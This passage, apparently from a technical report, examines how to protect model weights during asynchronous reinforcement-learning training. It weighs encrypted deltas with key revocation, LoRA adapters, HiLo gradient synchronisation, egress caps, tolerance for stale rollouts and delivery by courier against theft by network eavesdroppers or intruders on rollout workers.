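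A worker that joins mid-run needs the keys for the latest anchor and each delta since. With Hugging Face's default of an anchor every ten transfers, it needs at most ten keys. The key service should refuse requests for older keys and destroy them once no worker needs them. The old anchors in the bucket then become unreadable, even to a thief who copied the encrypted files earlier.

Failed workers need little special handling under confidential computing, because the hardware destroys its memory encryption keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. This helps protect the weights when machines are sent out for repair, although any copies of the weights on disk must also be encrypted. A replacement worker has to pass attestation before it receives any keys.

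Permission to fetch keys should expire quickly, perhaps after 15 or 20 minutes, so that a worker has to pass attestation again every few updates. With a much shorter limit, a brief failure of the key service could stop the run. A worker hijacked an hour after launch can still pass repeated attestation because the report, as Asad and Grunseid describe it, covers the software loaded at launch. Restarting workers regularly from a clean image would remove many intruders, but each restart requires reloading the model.

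NCCL's built-in encryption is a poor fit for this policy. NVIDIA tells operators to keep the shared key unchanged until the job ends, so they can't lock out one suspect worker without restarting the whole group. Encrypting each delta separately avoids this problem.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking a worker means the key service stops issuing it keys, so it can't decrypt the next version of the weights. It still has the last version unencrypted in memory. The operator can command the worker to erase that version, and this works if the worker's software is functioning properly, but it won't erase a copy that an intruder has on another machine.

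A later update doesn't make a stolen copy obsolete, because about 99% of the weights stay the same from one version to the next. Revoking an intruder's access protects only what the model learns afterward. If the operator cuts off the intruder at update 300 of 1,000, the intruder misses what the model learns in the last 700 updates, but an intruder cut off at update 990 already has nearly the finished model.

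## Sending rollout workers less, or updating them less often

A developer can also reduce the volume of weight traffic, which caps and encryption leave unchanged. The trainer can send the rollout workers something much smaller than the model, or let them use old weights for longer.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, gives the formula for each weight matrix *W*:

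W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and *B* and *A* are two thin matrices that form the adapter. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, 128 times fewer than *W*. The adapter's size is proportional to the rank.

*Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's TRL library now sends only the adapter to rollout workers. The trainer and the vLLM replicas run as separate jobs on separate machines and share a storage bucket. A rank-1 adapter takes up a few megabytes, so the trainer can send it through the bucket instead of over NCCL. A small proxy in front of the replicas signals them to load each new adapter and routes each rollout to the replica that has already cached the beginning of its text. LMSYS also built adapter-only synchronization into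 Miles, which keeps the frozen base model on every inference engine for the whole run.

The saving disappears if the trainer merges the adapter into the base model before sending it, because the merged matrices are as large as the originals. The saving also depends on the adapter's rank. A rank-64 adapter for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model takes up about 80 MB, while Hugging Face needed 20 to 35 MB for a delta from full training of a model that size. The adapter would be smaller than the delta only below a rank of roughly 16 to 28. Adapters have a greater advantage in larger models, because doubling both dimensions of a matrix quadruples its weights but only doubles those of an adapter of the same rank.

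### Sending gradients instead of weights

*Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026) shrinks the traffic further with a method called HiLo. For a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3-1.7B, HiLo reduced each update from 139.5 MB to 2.3 MB.

The trainer calculates the adapter's gradient, compresses it by keeping only its strongest directions, and sends the result to the workers. The trainer and each worker then run the same optimizer step on the compressed gradient, using their own copies of the optimizer's running averages, so they all end up with the same adapter. The trainer adds whatever the compression left out to the next gradient.

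With HiLo, the model solved 81.6% of Knights and Knaves logic puzzles within four attempts, compared with 83.2% when the trainer sent the whole adapter. At 62.5 megabits per second per worker, HiLo cut the update time from 33.1 seconds to 16.1. Without a bandwidth limit, it was 0.6 seconds slower because of the extra computation, and Li and colleagues expect no gain on links of several gigabits per second.

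HiLo works only if every worker applies every message once, in order, and gets the same numerical result as the trainer. In a test of 60 updates, a second machine reproduced the adapter bit for bit, but it had the same type of GPU and the same software. HiLo would be most useful on machines that are spread out and have different hardware, where nobody has yet checked whether the results still match. Each worker also needs about 558 MB to store the optimizer's averages.

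Deltas are much less effective for adapters. In a separate test with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that about 61% of the adapter's BF16 weights changed at each update. A delta that uses two bytes for each new value and one for its position would average 0.61 × 3 = 1.83 bytes per weight, against two for a full copy. The lossless method of Hu and colleagues saved slightly more, 16%. Fireworks' newer compression format shrank the adapter by about 72%, to 22.9 MB, but it took 12 to 14 seconds to encode each update and still produced far more data than the 1.3 MB that HiLo sent.

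The learning rate probably explains most of the difference from full training. These runs used 3 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the common rate for full RL. For a weight of 0.019, a step of that size is about four times the change needed to alter its BF16 value, so rounding erases few of the updates.

### When an adapter is enough

Schulman found that LoRA performed as well as full training in RL, even at small ranks. He had expected this because RL gives a model little information to store. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, so a batch of 512 answers provides at most 64 bytes. A thousand such batches provide at most 64 kB, far less than the 2.2 MB a rank-1 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B takes up.

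Schulman found that adapters learn less efficiently when a dataset exceeds their capacity. In some settings, large batches also hurt them more than they hurt full training, and a higher rank doesn't help. Adapters attached only to the attention matrices performed worse even with the same total number of trainable weights.

Very small adapters did less well in Li and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiments, where training at rank 1 reached 78.0%, about five points below rank 64. But those models learned from a larger teacher model that rated every token, which supplies far more information than one score per answer. The two findings are therefore compatible, and an adapter is a reasonable choice for RL with only such scores.

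It is less clear that an adapter would suit a frontier run, which may last months, use very large batches and teach many skills at once. Cursor had good reason to save bandwidth when training Composer 2, yet it sent changes to the full weights rather than an adapter. This is only weak evidence that its engineers doubted adapters would do as well, because the changes were already small enough for their links.

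### What a thief gains from each form

| What the trainer sends | Someone who intercepts it gets | An intruder on a rollout worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Nothing usable without the base model | The adapter and that machine's share of the base model |
| HiLo gradients | Nothing usable without the base, the starting adapter and all earlier messages | The same, plus the optimizer's averages |
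| Complete model in 8-bit form | A working model | That machine's share of a working model |
| One shard | A fragment that doesn't run | The shards on that machine |

An adapter is useless without the base model it modifies. Sending only adapters therefore protects well against someone who taps a network link or steals a storage token, provided the base model isn't stored in the same bucket as the adapters. It doesn't help against an intruder on the rollout workers, because the workers also hold the base model. If the base model fits on one machine, that machine has everything needed to run the newest version.

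Adapters also allow a much tighter cap on data leaving the trainers. A rank-1 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B is about 0.064% of the model's size. If the cap allowed just one such adapter per five-minute step, a thief using all of it would need 5.4 days to copy the full model, compared with 4.2 hours if the cap were set at Fireworks' average delta size. The developer would first have to get the base model to the workers, but it could do that once, on an encrypted drive.

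If a developer starts from a public model, though, the adapter is the only part that is secret. A thief could send it out under a cap of 10 megabits per second in about two seconds. Someone who has already stolen a private base model would likewise need only a few more megabytes for each later version. No practical egress limit can stop a file that small, so the developer would have to rely on encryption and control over destinations.

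Sending weights in eight bits instead of sixteen halves the traffic but does not help contain them, because the eight-bit copy is still a working model. BestHub's *vLLM Introduces Native RL API for Seamless Weight Synchronization* describes a test of more than 100 steps in which the rollout workers ran GLM-5.1 in FP8 while the trainer used BF16. Training was stable and performance rose.

A developer could make theft matter less by giving the workers a worse copy of the weights, but only up to a point, because the trainer needs rollouts from a model close to the one it is training. Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of up to 30 billion parameters on rollouts from quantized engines, which store weights in fewer bits. He traces the resulting instability to a small bias that accumulates with every step, and he found a correction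 for it. This makes coarser copies more usable for training, but a copy that produces useful rollouts will probably also be useful to a thief.

A single shard can't run on its own. Of the four forms in the table, only sharding reduces what an intruder can take from a worker.

### Correcting for old weights

Updating the workers less often makes their rollouts staler. The usual correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

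ratio = π(token) / μ(token)

where π is the probability that the current model gives the token and μ is the probability that the old model gave it when it generated the rollout.

Suppose the old model chose token A 20% of the time and token B 80%, and the new model would choose A 30% of the time and B 70%. Among 100 old rollouts, about 20 contain A and 80 contain B. The ratio of new to old probability is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for A and 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 for B. After weighting, A counts as 20 × 1.5 = 30 rollouts and B as 80 × 0.875 = 70, which are the counts we would expect from the new model.

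The correction becomes less reliable as the models drift apart. If the new model would rarely produce the old model's answers, most rollouts get almost no weight and a few dominate the update. The problem gets worse with longer answers when a method multiplies the per-token ratios across the whole answer. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that training methods therefore usually clip the ratios, which keeps them from becoming extreme but biases the update.

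The trainer and the inference engine can calculate slightly different probabilities even from identical weights, because their low-level programs, called kernels, do the arithmetic differently. This adds to the gap caused by old weights. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that importance sampling handles the smooth drift from old weights well, but not this fluctuating error. Its method, REINFORCE Zero, makes the trainer and the inference engine calculate exactly the same probabilities from the same weights, then uses the importance sampling ratios without clipping them.

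### How much staleness training can stand

REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates, learned with rollout weights 64 updates old, and completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training with the same aligned kernels. These results may not all come from the same run. The 64-update lag was in agentic tool use, while the maths runs used lags of 2 and 8, so the 20,000-update run may have had a much shorter lag.

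The method's main condition is that the two programs agree exactly. In earlier work on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Shen and colleagues achieved this with an 8.7% loss of rollout throughput. Ryabinin, writing two months before their November post, considered exact agreement impractical because of its overhead. The 8.7% loss suggests he was too pessimistic, at least for models that engineers have already adapted. But his objection still applies when workers use a coarser number format than the trainer. A developer who wants 8-bit workers and very old weights may need both his correction and importance sampling, which together beat importance sampling alone in his staleness tests.

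Other methods have also trained successfully on old rollouts. *Stable Asynchrony* reports stable training at 128 steps off-policy on maths and general reasoning benchmarks, with a method that keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the update. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, and its average score on two years of the AIME maths competition rose from 21.7 to 33.7.

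In the same work, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Python tools at a lag of about eight updates scored 6.8 points higher than a GRPO run at a lag of about one, with the same number of rollouts. The GRPO run had two sharp drops in accuracy, so the training method can matter more than a few updates of lag. The comparison doesn't show that staleness was harmless, because the runs differed in both method and lag.

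Staleness hurts training with ordinary methods. *Stale but Stable* (2026) found that training became less stable as rollouts aged, and that a fixed clipping limit worked poorly when some tokens were much staler than others. *Stable Asynchrony* reports that the usual clipping and masking work at low lag but are not robust at high lag. In Li and colleagues' distillation runs, updating the workers only every few steps could noticeably harm the student model.

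A mismatch between the trainer and rollout programs can also make a run fail, even when the weights are not especially old. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a GLM-5.2 run at Fireworks in which the reward collapsed around step 20, after clipping had discarded roughly 45% of the tokens. A run with exactly matched programs remained stable and discarded no tokens. An operator who lengthens the interval between weight updates without first fixing the mismatch may therefore blame old weights for a failure that the mismatch caused.

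Software defaults are still designed for fresh weights. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* advises starting with about one step of lag. NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* describes a setting that discards rollouts older than a chosen age. With a maximum age of one, a rollout from version 10 can train version 10 or 11, but the software discards it at version 12. An operator who updated the workers every 64 steps without raising that limit would lose nearly all the workers' rollouts.

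The evidence supports a lag of about eight for well-chosen methods and makes 64 plausible. It comes mostly from small and medium-sized models, and the results for the longest lags come from a few recent methods tested by their own developers.

### What a longer interval does to traffic

A longer interval reduces the number of transfers, but each delta then covers more changes. If an update takes *τ* minutes and the trainer sends weights every *k* updates, the daily traffic is

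D = (1,440 / kτ) × 1.5 c(k) × M

where *M* is the size of the model in BF16 and *c(k)* is the share of weights that differ between versions *k* updates apart. The factor of 1.5 again assumes three bytes for each changed weight.

The first two values of *c*, about 1% for one update and less than 2% for eight, come from Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements. Nobody has published a value for 64 updates. The share would be 4% if it doubled again, and 8% if it grew with the square root of the interval. The table assumes five-minute updates and a 1 TB model.

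| Weights sent | Transfers per day | Size of each | Daily traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 288 | 15 GB | 4.3 TB |
| Every 8 updates | 36 | Under 30 GB | Under 1.1 TB |
| Every 64 updates | 4.5 | 60–120 GB, estimated | 0.3–0.5 TB |
| Once a day, as a full copy | 1 | 1 TB | 1 TB |

Transferring weights one-eighth as often thus cuts traffic about fourfold. Transferring them 1/64 as often might cut it 8- to 16-fold, although slow, steady changes could by then have altered many more weights than estimated. Sending one full copy a day uses less data than sending a delta after every update.

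If the cap equals the average traffic, a thief using all of it would need about 5.6 hours to take a full uncompressed copy at the shortest interval, and two to four days if weights are sent every 64 updates. But to stay under so low a cap, the trainer has to spread each transfer over the whole interval. With a 64-update interval, the weights would be 64 updates old when they arrived and 128 when the next version replaced them. Keeping the lag below 64 would mean sending weights every 32 updates, which gives up some of the reduction in traffic.

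An adapter stays the same size however many updates it covers, so sending it half as often halves the traffic. Sending a rank-1 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B every 64 updates takes about 10 MB a day. If outgoing traffic were capped at that rate, copying out the full model would take almost a year. Sending less often doesn't reduce HiLo's traffic, because its workers need every gradient, whether sent singly or in batches of 64.

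### Weights by courier

The SL5 draft's rule that large transfers between sites must travel on physical media would be easier to follow if weight updates were infrequent. Suppose a courier makes one round trip a day, two hours each way, bringing new weights to the workers and taking their finished rollouts back to the trainer. The trainer saves a version at midnight, and the workers start using it at 2 a.m. and collect rollouts for 24 hours. Those rollouts reach the trainer at 4 a.m. on the second day, and it learns from them until the next delivery a day later.

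The rollouts are therefore 28 to 52 hours behind the trainer. At five minutes per update, that is 336 to 624 updates, about five to ten times the lag that REINFORCE Zero handled and far more than even the 128 steps in *Stable Asynchrony*. With the methods tested so far, daily couriers are not plausible for a run that updates every five minutes.

They look more plausible for slow runs. If each update takes an hour, the same rollouts are 28 to 52 updates old, within the range that REINFORCE Zero handled. Staying within the limit of 64 requires updates that take at least about 49 minutes each. A developer could slow updates to that pace by using much larger batches, but would get fewer updates from the same number of rollouts. More frequent trips would also help. With five-minute updates and sites an hour apart, a courier would have to leave roughly every 100 minutes to stay within the limit.

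*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives some reason to think longer delays could work. Its method can train entirely on a fixed set of old rollouts, and it improved models on two collections of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. Long agentic tasks are harder, because once a model has changed its approach, training needs fresh rollouts that show where the new approach fails.

### What rarer updates leave in place

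Updating rollout workers less often does not reduce the number of copies of the weights, because each replica still needs a complete model. The copies are older, but in a run of 20,000 updates, a version 64 updates behind the trainer lacks only 0.3% of the training.

Less frequent transfers would be easier for people to supervise. A security team can't sensibly approve 288 transfers a day, but it could check four or five, confirming the destination and expected size before each one starts. That would restore some of the human control over copying weights that RAND recommends.
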